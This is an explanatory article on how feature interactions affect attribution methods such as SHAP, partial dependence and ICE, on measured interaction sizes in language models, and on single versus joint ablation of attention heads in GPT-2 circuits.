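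But the mean absolute value is 0.5 for both features in both the product and additive models, so it does not show whether features interact or which ones do. It also loses the direction of the effect and dilutes rare effects. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) modelled the risk of death for 14,407 people using 79 features. They plotted each person's scores and found risk factors with rare but large effects. A ranking by mean size can place such factors near the bottom.

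A feature can affect a model's output even if its mean absolute SHAP value is exactly zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a counterexample in which all the data lie on a ring. The model's output on the ring depends on both features, yet the first feature has a SHAP value of zero in every real case. The SHAP calculation combines feature values from different cases, so it also uses the model's outputs away from the ring, which the researchers chose to offset the feature's effect on the ring.

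To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero at every combination of values that shuffling can produce, the model does not depend on the feature at any of those combinations. A large mean after shuffling is harder to interpret, because it may come from combinations that never occur.

### Vertical spread in dependence plots

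A SHAP dependence plot keeps the individual scores by showing each case as a dot, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If the feature does not interact with other features, cases with the same value have the same score, and the dots form a thin curve. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) shows that for such a feature in a boosted-tree model, this curve is the PD curve, apart from a vertical shift.

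When the feature interacts with another, the dots at a single value spread out vertically. In the product model, cases with x₁ = 1 have dots at 0.5 and −0.5. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes a model of the risk of death in which people with the same systolic blood pressure had different scores for it. Colouring the dots by age suggested an interaction, and a separate score for the pair confirmed that age accounted for most of the spread.

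SHAP values spread less than the curves on a centred ICE plot because each feature gets only a share of the interaction. For f = x₁x₂x₃, the centred ICE curves at x₁ = 1 are at 1 and −1, while the SHAP values are at ⅓ and −⅓. Herbinger and colleagues also saw a reduction in their small neural network, where the slopes were about −3 and 3 but the SHAP values had only half the slope. If the analyst splits the data and recomputes the scores with each region's own background, the full slopes return, since the interaction has become a main effect within each region.

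*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) compares the two kinds of plot on a standard test function with an interaction between x₁ and x₂. Both kinds showed the interaction, but the SHAP plots made it less obvious that the two features have little effect when both are small.

### Pure, partial and full effects

PD, SHAP and ICE can give different answers about the same feature of the same model. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, explain much of this by how much of each interaction a method includes:

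- A pure effect is the change from setting the feature while all the others vary over the background. It contains only the main effect.
- A full effect is the change from setting the feature when all the others already have the case's values. It contains the main effect and the whole of every interaction that involves the feature.
- A partial effect contains the main effect and a share of each interaction.

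PD measures the pure effect, SHAP the partial effect and a centred ICE curve the full effect. The table gives all three for x₁ at (1, 1), with a balanced background.

| Model | Pure | Partial (SHAP) | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ − 2x₁x₂ | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If a feature's pure and full effects differ, the feature interacts with others. Checking this takes little computation. Fumagalli and colleagues note that each effect requires only two PD values, whereas an exact SHAP value requires one for every possible set of features. Equal effects in one case do not rule out interactions, because interactions can cancel, as the two in f = x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ do at (1, 1, 1). It is therefore safer to compare the effects over many cases. The one-against-all H-statistic does this by summing the squared differences in its numerator.

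Permutation importance, a common measure for whole datasets, is also a full effect. To compute it, an analyst shuffles one column and records how much the model's error grows. Suppose the outcome equals x₁x₂ and the model predicts it perfectly. Shuffling x₁ flips the sign of half the predictions, making each of them wrong by 2, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 2. Permutation importance therefore detects a feature whose PD curve is flat, but it does not separate the feature's main effect from its interactions.

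In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues found that median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, particularly through interactions with latitude and longitude. They also tested a language model trained to judge film reviews on the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The model scored it 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with a baseline of 0.54. The word "but" had a negative pure effect but positive partial and full effects. It interacted strongly with both "bad" and "enjoyable", as expected of a word that contrasts the two.

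### Regions in which methods agree

Methods can also disagree when features are correlated, because some use only background cases that match the case under study, while others combine values freely. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues prove that any difference between two methods' scores comes from interactions if the methods average over the same background, and from correlations between the features if they treat interactions the same way.

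GRANITE searches for regions where two chosen methods give the same results. It grows a decision tree, as REPID does, but each split reduces the difference between the two methods' results. The paper uses the example f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₂ is −1 or 1 equally often. The pure effect of x₁ is 0, and its full effect is 3x₁x₂. After a split on x₂, both effects are 3x₁ in one region and −3x₁ in the other. Because x₃ and x₄ are correlated, methods also give different results for x₄, and a split on x₃ removes that difference.

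The researchers tested GRANITE on the bike data with three types of model. They learned the regions from the training data, measured the remaining disagreement on test data and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives the results for a neural network, as a percentage of the disagreement before any split.

| Methods compared | Source of disagreement | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
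| ICE and PD | Interactions | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Permutation importance and its pure version | Interactions | 36% | 12% | 3% |
| PD and its version for matching cases | Correlations | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| Permutation importance and its version for matching cases | Correlations | 21% | 9% | 2% |

The bike data suit this approach because the type of day changes the effect of the hour abruptly. Smooth interactions can need many regions, so Herbinger and colleagues offer a version that splits only to remove interactions among three or more features and leaves pairwise interactions intact. In a simulation with 2,000 cases, this version needed one split and left one smooth pairwise interaction in each region.

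Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it may seem. In a region with a single case, no feature varies, so all methods agree trivially. This is one reason GRANITE requires a minimum number of cases per region. Methods that agree can also share errors, for instance when the model is wrong about the data.

### Credit for features that the model does not use

Amoukou and Brunel tested attribution scores on models whose relevant features they knew. Their first model has six independent features, uniform between −1 and 1:

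f = X₁ + X₂ if X₆ ≤ 0, and f = X₃ + X₄ if X₆ > 0

For a case with X₆ ≤ 0, a good local method should rank X₁ and X₂ above X₃, X₄ and X₅. The second model adds squares and square roots, and the third adds products of features and a second switch. The researchers left the switching features out of the evaluation. If a case used k other features, they counted how many of these had scores among the k largest in absolute value.

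They compared SHAP with LIME and LOCO. LIME fits a simple linear model to predictions for artificial cases near the one under study. LOCO retrains the model without a feature and measures how much the error increases, which gives each feature one score for the whole dataset. Their own method, R-LOCO, computes this increase for each case, groups cases with similar results and gives every case the mean scores of its group. The table lists the share of correct features over 50 runs.

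| Method | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

SHAP gives credit to features that the model ignores in a given case. When X₆ ≤ 0, the model ignores X₃, but the SHAP value of X₃ includes orders in which the analyst sets X₃ before X₆. Until the analyst sets X₆, the model still uses X₃ in half of the background cases, so X₃ receives credit. Averaging over all orders gives scores of 0.75x₁ and 0.75x₂ for the features the model uses, and 0.25x₃ and 0.25x₄ for those it ignores.

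However, these formulas do not explain a result as low as 41%. Ranking the features by the size of these scores would pick the correct ones about 80% of the time, while choosing two of the five at random would give 40%. The way the experiment estimated or ranked the scores probably lowered the figure, so the table is poor evidence of how often SHAP fails.

Whether the remaining credit is an error depends on what the score is for. SHAP compares a case with a background in which X₆ also varies, and X₃ matters in that comparison. Someone who wants to know which features affect this prediction while X₆ stays fixed should use the full effect, which is zero for X₃.

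R-LOCO depends on finding good groups, and its developers give an example where it cannot find them. If the output is X₂ when X₁ ≥ 0 and −X₂ otherwise, removing either feature adds X₂² to the squared error, whatever the value of X₁. R-LOCO puts cases with opposite effects in the same group because squaring removes the sign. Adding the signed change in the prediction to each case's results separates them.

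### Scores for pairs and larger sets

Lundberg and colleagues observe that one number per feature necessarily mixes main effects with interactions. Shapley interaction scores avoid this by also giving credit to pairs or larger sets. For features 1 and 2, the calculation starts from the effect of setting both features, minus the effects of setting each one alone:

D(W) = PD(W, 1 and 2) − PD(W and 1) − PD(W and 2) + PD(W)

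The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of D(W) over all sets W of other features already at the case's values. With only two features, W is always empty, so the score is D(∅). At (1, 1), the score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the product model and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for the additive model. The pair score therefore distinguishes the two models at (1, 1), even though their SHAP values there are identical.

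Pair scores can still include parts of larger interactions. For f = x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), D is 0 when x₃ varies over the background and 1 when x₃ has the case's value. The index averages the two and gives the pair x₁ and x₂ a score of 0.5, although the model has no two-way interaction. Fumagalli and colleagues describe a family of scores that covers sets of features up to a chosen size k. With k = 1, the scores are ordinary SHAP values. When k equals the number of features, every functional ANOVA term has its own score, but that is far too many scores to read.

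Exact scores take a lot of computation because they need PD(W) for every set of features. A model with d features has 2ᵈ such sets, which is 2,048 for the bike network's eleven inputs and about a million for 20 features. For a prompt of 1,000 words, the number of sets has 302 digits.

Lundberg and colleagues estimated that, for a dataset of 10,745 medical visits with 333 features, general-purpose sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to compute ordinary SHAP values and more than three years to compute the interaction scores. Their faster algorithm computes both exactly but works only for decision trees. For language models, researchers have to limit the search, and methods such as SPEX and ProxySPEX do this by assuming that only a few of the possible interactions are large.

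## How large interactions are in language models

If main effects account for most of what a language model does, averages over prompts lose little. The invented examples in earlier sections prove that interactions can hide an effect completely, but they can't show how large interactions are in trained models. Several groups have measured their size by dividing the variance of a model's output or internal activations between main effects and interactions.

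### Masking parts of a prompt

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, studied one prompt at a time. They masked some of its words or sentences, replacing them with a placeholder token, and ran the model again. Each feature then has two values, kept or masked. One of their examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns a classifier's score from positive to negative, because "fails" then stands alone. These invented scores show the arithmetic:

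| Score | "fails" kept | "fails" masked |
|---|---|---|
| "never" kept | 3 | −1 |
| "never" masked | −3 | 1 |

Let s be 1 for a kept word and −1 for a masked one. The four scores then follow the formula

f = s(never) + 2 × s(never) × s(fails)

The main effect of "never" contributes 1² = 1 to the variance, the interaction contributes 2² = 4, and "fails" has no main effect. Scores for single words can therefore explain at most 20% of the variance.

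With more features, the formula has one term for every set T of features:

f = Σ F(T) × (product of s over the features in T)

Kang and colleagues call this a Fourier transform. If each feature is equally likely to be kept or masked, it is also the functional ANOVA decomposition, and F(T)² is the variance of the term for T. The best possible single-feature scores therefore explain exactly the share of the variance that comes from main effects. The rest comes from interactions, because the same masked text always gives the same score, so there is no random noise.

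The table lists the share of variance in the model's output that three kinds of explanation predicted on new random masks. The single-feature and pair explanations are regressions on which features were kept. The reviews are of films, with words as features, and the output is the positive score of DistilBERT, a small model trained to judge sentiment. DROP's questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and the features are also words. HotpotQA's questions draw on several Wikipedia articles, and the features are sentences. For both question sets, the model is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the output is the log-probability of its original answer, averaged over tokens.

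| Dataset | Features in the input | Single features | Singles and pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reviews | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews | 128–255 | 0.63 | too many to compute | 0.82 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | too many to compute | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 128–255 | 0.43 | too many to compute | 0.67 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.44 | too many to compute | 0.48 |
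| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | too many to compute | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.53 | too many to compute | 0.63 |

Main effects explain most of the variance in reviews, where many words push the score in one direction regardless of the others. In the question sets they explain about half or less, plausibly because a sentence that names a person may be useless without the sentence that says what the person did. Interactions among three or more features also matter in the question sets. For the shortest HotpotQA inputs, adding triples to the regression raised the share of variance explained from 0.63 to 0.77, and adding sets of four raised it to 0.84.

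SPEX improves on single features by 0.04 to 0.49, and by about 0.1 for the longest inputs in each dataset. In the longest reviews, it still leaves 29% of the variance unexplained, which must be mostly interactions too small or too numerous for it to find.

Comparing SPEX with SHAP would exaggerate the role of interactions, so the regression on single features is the fairer comparison. SHAP values are designed to add up to the score of the complete text, so they are poor at predicting the score when half the text is missing. On the longest reviews, they predicted far worse than a constant.

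Some measured effects are closer to additive. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) report that main effects explained a median of about 75% of the variance in the log-odds between two answers. The share ranged from roughly 30% to 99% across models and types of prompt.

### Searching for a few large interactions

A long prompt has too many sets of words to compute every F(T), so SPEX assumes that only a few values are large and searches for those. It works as follows:

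1. Run the model on a group of masks chosen so that the results reveal 256 sums. Each sum combines the values F(T) of many sets. If large values are rare, many sums contain only one of them.
2. Repeat the runs with some features switched, so that kept ones become masked and masked ones become kept. In each sum, F(T) changes sign if T contains an odd number of the switched features.
3. Identify T from its pattern of sign changes. The switches follow an error-correcting code from digital communication, which allows SPEX to recover T even if smaller values have disturbed some of the signs.
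4. Estimate F(T), subtract it from every sum that includes it and search again, because the subtraction may leave another large value on its own.

SPEX uses three groupings of the sets, and the settings in these experiments suit interactions of up to about five features. Inputs of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 words took 43,008 runs of the model. For the longest reviews, SPEX produced 82 terms on average, far fewer than the number of words.

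In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". Using SPEX, the researchers found that both occurrences, together with "pulling" and "lever", jointly pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the combination recalled the original puzzle, though one example can't establish that.

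Tens of thousands of runs take a lot of compute for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needed about a tenth as many runs for equally accurate predictions. It masks features at random, trains boosted decision trees to predict the model's output from the masks, and calculates F(T) exactly from the trees. About 200 terms matched the accuracy of the full set. Across film reviews, both question sets and a set of captioned images, ProxySPEX explained about 15% to 25% more of the variance than a regression on single features.

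The trees work well because the interactions tend to be hierarchical, meaning that a strong interaction usually comes with strong terms for smaller sets of the same features. Butler and colleagues examined 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. They removed one feature at a time from each of the strongest terms, and over 80% of the remaining sets were also among the strongest terms. This figure is somewhat inflated because it includes main effects, which pass this test easily because removing their only feature leaves just the constant. But almost every strong interaction could be built up one feature at a time through other strong terms, so at least one of its features had a strong main effect.

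This is partly reassuring for averaged summaries, because a search by main effects would usually find at least one member of a strong interaction. But it could miss the others, as it would miss "fails" in the invented example. The trees performed poorly in a simulation with interactions that had no smaller counterparts, so ProxySPEX is a poor tool for testing whether such interactions exist.

### Facts and the tasks that test them

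*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested whether a language model's success depends separately on the fact being tested and on the task used to test it. The study used 230 facts, such as the capital of France, and six tasks, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. Each combination of fact and task had ten differently worded prompts. The model was OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published versions saved during training.

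For each prompt, the researchers took the probability of the first token of the correct answer, adjusted it for the chance of guessing correctly and took the logarithm. They then divided its variance into four parts:

log-probability = mean + fact + task + (fact and task) + wording

If knowledge were equally available for every task, the interaction between fact and task would be zero. The table gives the shares at five points in training. The last column, calculated from the published shares, compares the interaction's share with the combined share of fact and interaction.

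| Version of the model | Task | Fact | Interaction | Wording | Interaction / (fact + interaction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 57% |
| End of first pretraining stage | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 50% |
| End of pretraining | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 45% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 40% |
| Final model | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 40% |

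The interaction grew from 0.10 late in the first stage to between 0.21 and 0.23 after post-training. Wording differences alone would create an apparent interaction of about 0.03 in the final model, so most of the 0.23 is real.

An averaged knowledge score keeps the fact effect and discards the interaction. In the final model, it would capture about 60% of the differences between facts within a task, so it is a fair way to rank facts by how well the model knows them overall, but an unreliable way to predict whether the model will get a particular fact right on a particular task. The interaction's share rose largely because the task effect shrank as the model learned to handle every format. The interaction became smaller relative to the fact effect, so its rising share doesn't mean that the average became less reliable.

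Training records point to the same dependence on the task. Elhelo and colleagues checked 1,031 pairs of one fact and one task. In every pair, the model was competent at the task and could already retrieve the fact on a different task. In 47.9% of the pairs, it still could not reliably retrieve the fact on the paired task.

### Interactions inside the network

*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies functional ANOVA to activations, the vectors that a network computes internally. In each prompt, an event runs from a date in one month to a date in another, and the model must supply the month that is the same length of time after a third month. For January, March and May, the answer is July. The researchers varied all three months independently and decomposed the vector at the last token after each layer. For vectors, the squared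 length of a term replaces its variance.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the share of the interaction between the first two months peaked at layer 15. This interaction was organised by the gap between the months. Its share began to fall around layers 17 and 18, where the three-way interaction grew sharply in share and became organised by the answer. A similar sequence appeared in seven models and for hours, weekdays and musical notes, although the change was more gradual in the Gemma models.

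To test whether the model used these terms, Arora and colleagues subtracted them from the activation. Removing the interaction between the first two months reduced accuracy most around layers 15 to 17, and removing the three-way interaction reduced it sharply in later layers. From about layer 18, keeping only the mean and the three-way term gave better accuracy than the unmodified model, so the main effects of the months were unnecessary at that point and may have interfered. The other two pairwise interactions also had clear structure, but removing them changed little, so finding an interaction is not evidence that the model uses it.

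This is an extreme case by design. For any two fixed months, each choice of the third leads to a different answer, so averaging over the third month mixes all twelve answers equally. The correct answer depends only on a three-way interaction, like the product x₁x₂x₃ in earlier sections. The experiment shows that language models can compute such functions, but not how often ordinary text requires them.

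Ordinary text looks closer to additive in a study of single words. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. They averaged each word's activations over its contexts in each class, then split these averages into effects of the word, the class and their interaction. They compared estimates from two halves of the data so that random differences between contexts would not count as interaction.

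The six models, from the OPT-BabyLM and Pythia families, had between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The interaction was almost absent before the first layer, with a share below 0.01, and grew with depth. In the deepest layer, the shares were:

| Comparison | Word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 0.66–0.85 | 0.04–0.08 | 0.10–0.25 |
| Subject or object | 0.83–0.90 | 0.05–0.10 | 0.05–0.09 |

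The word effect dominates, so one average vector per word keeps most of the differences in this comparison. But the interaction between word and class is often larger than the effect of class (noun or verb) alone, so adding a general "verb" vector to the average for "walk" would miss much of what distinguishes the verb "walk" from the noun.

Networks may learn some interaction even when the language has none. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages, some with purely additive structure. Networks with a nonlinear activation function still learned a small interaction from the additive languages, with a median share of 0.006 in the widest networks.

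### Why the shares are hard to compare

The output scale alone can create or remove an interaction, as with rain and bike rentals, so a share of 0.23 in one study and 0.41 in another does not mean that interactions are almost twice as large in the second. Suppose a prompt can contain neither, either or both of two clues, and all four combinations are equally common. The log-odds of an answer start at −8, and each clue adds 6.

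| Output | No clue | One clue | Both clues | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −8 | −2 | 4 | 0% |
| Log-probability | −8.0 | −2.1 | −0.02 | 10% |
| Probability | 0.0003 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 22% |

Even the direction of the interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. In probability, a clue adds 0.12 on its own and 0.86 when the other is present, so the clues strengthen each other. In log-probability, it adds 5.9 on its own and 2.1 when the other is present, so they weaken each other. Log-odds are suited to studying how a model combines evidence, while probabilities are closer to what a user experiences.

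Log-probabilities also give great weight to answers that the model would almost never produce. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.0001 counts for about twice as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. In the study of facts, omitting the adjustment for guessing raised the interaction share in the final model from 0.23 to 0.41, with the same model and prompts. Activations have a scale problem too, so Houghton and colleagues rescaled every dimension to keep a few with very large variance from dominating the result.

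The range of inputs matters as well. Suppose a two-word phrase raises a score only if both words are present, and masking keeps each word with probability p. The interaction's share of the variance is then

(1 − p) / (1 + p)

Suppose an output is 1 when two particular words are both present and 0 otherwise. The interaction between the words accounts for 33% of the output's variance when masking randomly removes half the words, as in the SPEX experiments, but only 5% when it removes a tenth. Prompts are not normally masked, so shares measured on half-masked text may overstate the interactions that matter in normal use. These shares also depend on how the model responds to text unlike what people usually write.

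Adding another source of variation can make an interaction look smaller without changing it. When Elhelo and colleagues pooled 100 versions of the model from the first pretraining stage, the consistent part of the interaction between fact and task was 2.3% of the total variation, since much of that variation came from training progress. The interaction Houghton and colleagues measured falls to between 2% and 8% of the total if the total includes differences between the contexts in which a word appears.

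Finally, the result depends on the unit that researchers vary. If they treat "never fails" as one feature, the interaction between its words becomes part of that feature's main effect. The HotpotQA shares cover only interactions between sentences, not within them.

Even if interactions reliably account for only a very small share of the variance, they can still decide the output on rare prompts, because variance is an average over all prompts. Suppose a model's log-odds have an additive part with a variance of 1, and a particular combination of words adds 10 in one prompt out of 10,000. The combination contributes about 10² / 10,000 = 0.01 to the variance, or 1% of the total. An additive description could explain 99% of the variance and still be wrong by 10 in every affected prompt, which is enough to move the probability of an answer from below 1% to above 99%.

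## Removing one component at a time inside a network

Ablating one attention head or feed-forward layer measures its full effect in one context, where all the other components are present, instead of averaging over their states. A full effect, in the sense used earlier for features, includes every interaction the component takes part in within that context. An interaction that would show up only in a different context stays hidden.

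### OR, AND and additive arrangements

Suppose an output depends on two components, A and B, each either working or removed. In an OR arrangement, the output is 1 if at least one of them works. In an AND arrangement, it is 1 only if both work. In an additive arrangement, each working component contributes 0.5. The interaction term compares the joint effect with the two single effects:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

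| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Restore A alone | Mean effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher who removes one component at a time would conclude that neither part of the OR arrangement matters. In the AND arrangement, each part would seem responsible for the whole output, and the two effects would add up to twice the output.

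The last column averages the effect of A over the two states of B. This average is 0.5 in every row, so it does not distinguish the arrangements. Single ablation gives three different numbers, but it gives zero for the OR arrangement, just as it would for a component that does nothing.

"Restore A alone" starts with both components removed and switches A back on. The effect of restoring A minus the effect of removing it equals the interaction term in every row. This always holds for a pair because both calculations combine the same four outputs. Running the experiment from both starting points reveals an interaction that neither would reveal alone.

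### What circuit searches find

Most searches for circuits corrupt a working run by replacing its signals, one connection at a time, with signals from a changed prompt. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that this method finds every connection in AND gates and in additive arrangements, which they call ADDER gates, but misses some connections in OR gates. The reverse method, restoring clean signals in a corrupted run, finds every connection in OR and ADDER gates but misses some in AND gates.

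A step-by-step search finds only one of the two connections into an OR gate with inputs A and B. Corrupting the connection from A changes nothing, so the search discards it and leaves it corrupted. Corrupting the connection from B then destroys the output, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. Either circuit reproduces the model's output but omits one of the gate's two input connections.

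Chen and colleagues propose running both kinds of search. Connections found only by the corrupting search belong to AND gates, those found only by the restoring search belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. The circuits found by the two searches need to be about the same size, or some ADDER connections will get the wrong label.

The AND, OR and ADDER labels were tested on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The single removals are a weak test of the OR label, because a connection gets that label only if corrupting it had already seemed to have little effect.

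Combining the searches also made the results more repeatable. One method learns which connections to keep. When it used corruption alone, the 1,000-connection circuits it found differed more between random seeds, by about 90 connections on average. In a circuit whose components had known functions, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates typically joined components with different functions.

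It is still unclear how common OR gates are. One search method found nearly equal numbers of the three types of connection, while another found far more ADDER connections. Real components also produce graded outputs, so many pairs will fall between the three ideal cases.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-studied example of an OR-like arrangement involves prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification and measure the margin, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues described three main attention heads, called name movers, that copy the correct name to the end of the prompt, and eight backup heads that contribute more when the main heads are removed.

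Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, compared single and joint ablations of these heads. The intact margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single-head effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together reduces performance almost twice as much as the sum of their individual effects. Removing random sets of eleven heads had roughly additive effects, so the number of heads removed does not alone explain the difference.

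The interaction is mainly between the two groups, since neither group's joint effect exceeds the sum of its single-head effects. Treating each group as one component gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. Removing the backups lowers the margin by 0.30 while the main heads work, and by 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 once the main heads are gone. The two groups form only a partial OR gate, because removing either one alone lowers the margin. Without all eleven heads, the margin is still 1.27, so other components must also support the answer.

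Gong and colleagues turned this comparison into a search method called conditional co-ablation. The researcher chooses a set of main heads and scores every other head:

growth = size of the head's effect with the main heads removed − size of its effect in the intact model

The change in a head's effect between the two conditions is exactly the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads, including those that involve several of them at once. The method gives this total but does not separate the individual interactions. It needs only two runs per candidate head, plus one with the main heads removed, for a total of 283 runs for the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small.

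With three heads removed, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for removing one head at a time and 50% for guessing. Removing other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, gave about 40%. However, only four of the top eight heads were documented backups.

This test favours co-ablation, because Wang's group had also found the backups by removing the main heads. Gong and colleagues therefore chose a second reference set using only measurements of the intact model. On that set, co-ablation scored 98% and single ablation 44%.

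To test whether the backups' response matters, they also removed the main heads while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run, so the backups could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Twelve further tests on GPT-2 small covered four groups of heads. In eleven of them, growth correlated positively with the results of similar freezing experiments, but the average rank correlation across the twelve was only 0.12.

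### Self-repair or standing opposition

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the apparent repair comes from a response already present in the intact model, although the term suggests that some components are dormant and switch on when others fail.

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a main head adds 3 to the margin, and a later head always subtracts a third of whatever the main head adds. The intact margin is 3 − 1 = 2. Removing the main head also leaves the later head with nothing to subtract, so the margin falls to 0. The measured effect is 2, although the main head contributed 3, as if something had repaired a third of the damage. Removing the later head raises the margin to 3, an effect of −1, and removing both heads costs 2. The interaction is therefore

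2 − 2 − (−1) = +1

The OR gate gives the same value, but here the later head never supported the answer. A positive interaction alone is therefore not evidence of a backup.

Ahmad and colleagues tested their account by changing the main signal gradually. They set a main component's output to a dose λ, where +1 is its normal value, −1 is its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between them. At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the margin and fitted a straight line:

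contribution = own part + γλ

A component with a negative γ is called a counterweight because it contributes more to the answer as the main signal weakens. A component can be a counterweight even if it supports the answer at every dose.

Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were tested on judging whether statements were true. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers had chosen components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for the models as a whole. Lines fitted to the results at three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation.

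On the name task in GPT-2 small, researchers changed two of the three main heads and studied ten later heads. Seven of the later heads responded linearly, and all seven counteracted the main heads. The strongest had a slope of −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next strongest. Earlier research had found that this strongest head suppresses the name the model is about to predict.

The measurements by Gong and colleagues partly fit this account. They calculated how much each group of heads added directly to the margin, ignoring its effects through later components:

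| Heads | Intact model | Main heads removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The other heads offset as much of the loss as the backups did. In the intact model, they together lowered the model's preference for the correct name, and much of their change came from lowering it less. The backups already raised that preference and raised it more after the removal, so their change can't be explained the same way.

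### What would separate the two accounts

The two accounts predict different curves as the main signal weakens. A dormant backup should stay near its resting level until the signal falls below some threshold, and then rise. A standing response should change in proportion to the signal from the start.

Gong and colleagues came close to this test by reducing the main heads' output in four equal steps. The average damage from removing a backup head rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This favours a standing response, at least for the documented backups.

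But these figures are averages over prompts, and averaging can turn sudden switches into a straight line. Suppose the backup switches on suddenly in every prompt, but at thresholds spread evenly between 0% and 100% of the signal removed. The backup is then on in a quarter of the prompts when a quarter of the signal is gone, and in half of them when half is gone. The average rises in a straight line, although no single prompt shows a gradual response. Ahmad and colleagues also fitted their lines to averages over prompts. A better test would plot one curve per head and prompt, like an ICE plot with the fraction of the signal removed on the horizontal axis.

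Such a test should also use the same intervention for both accounts. Gong and colleagues deleted three main heads, while Ahmad and colleagues replaced the outputs of two and left the third working. The studies disagree about at least one backup head, head 6 in layer 10. Its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 in the deletion experiment, but Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response. The difference might come from the third main head or from the measures used, since a direct contribution leaves out effects through later components.

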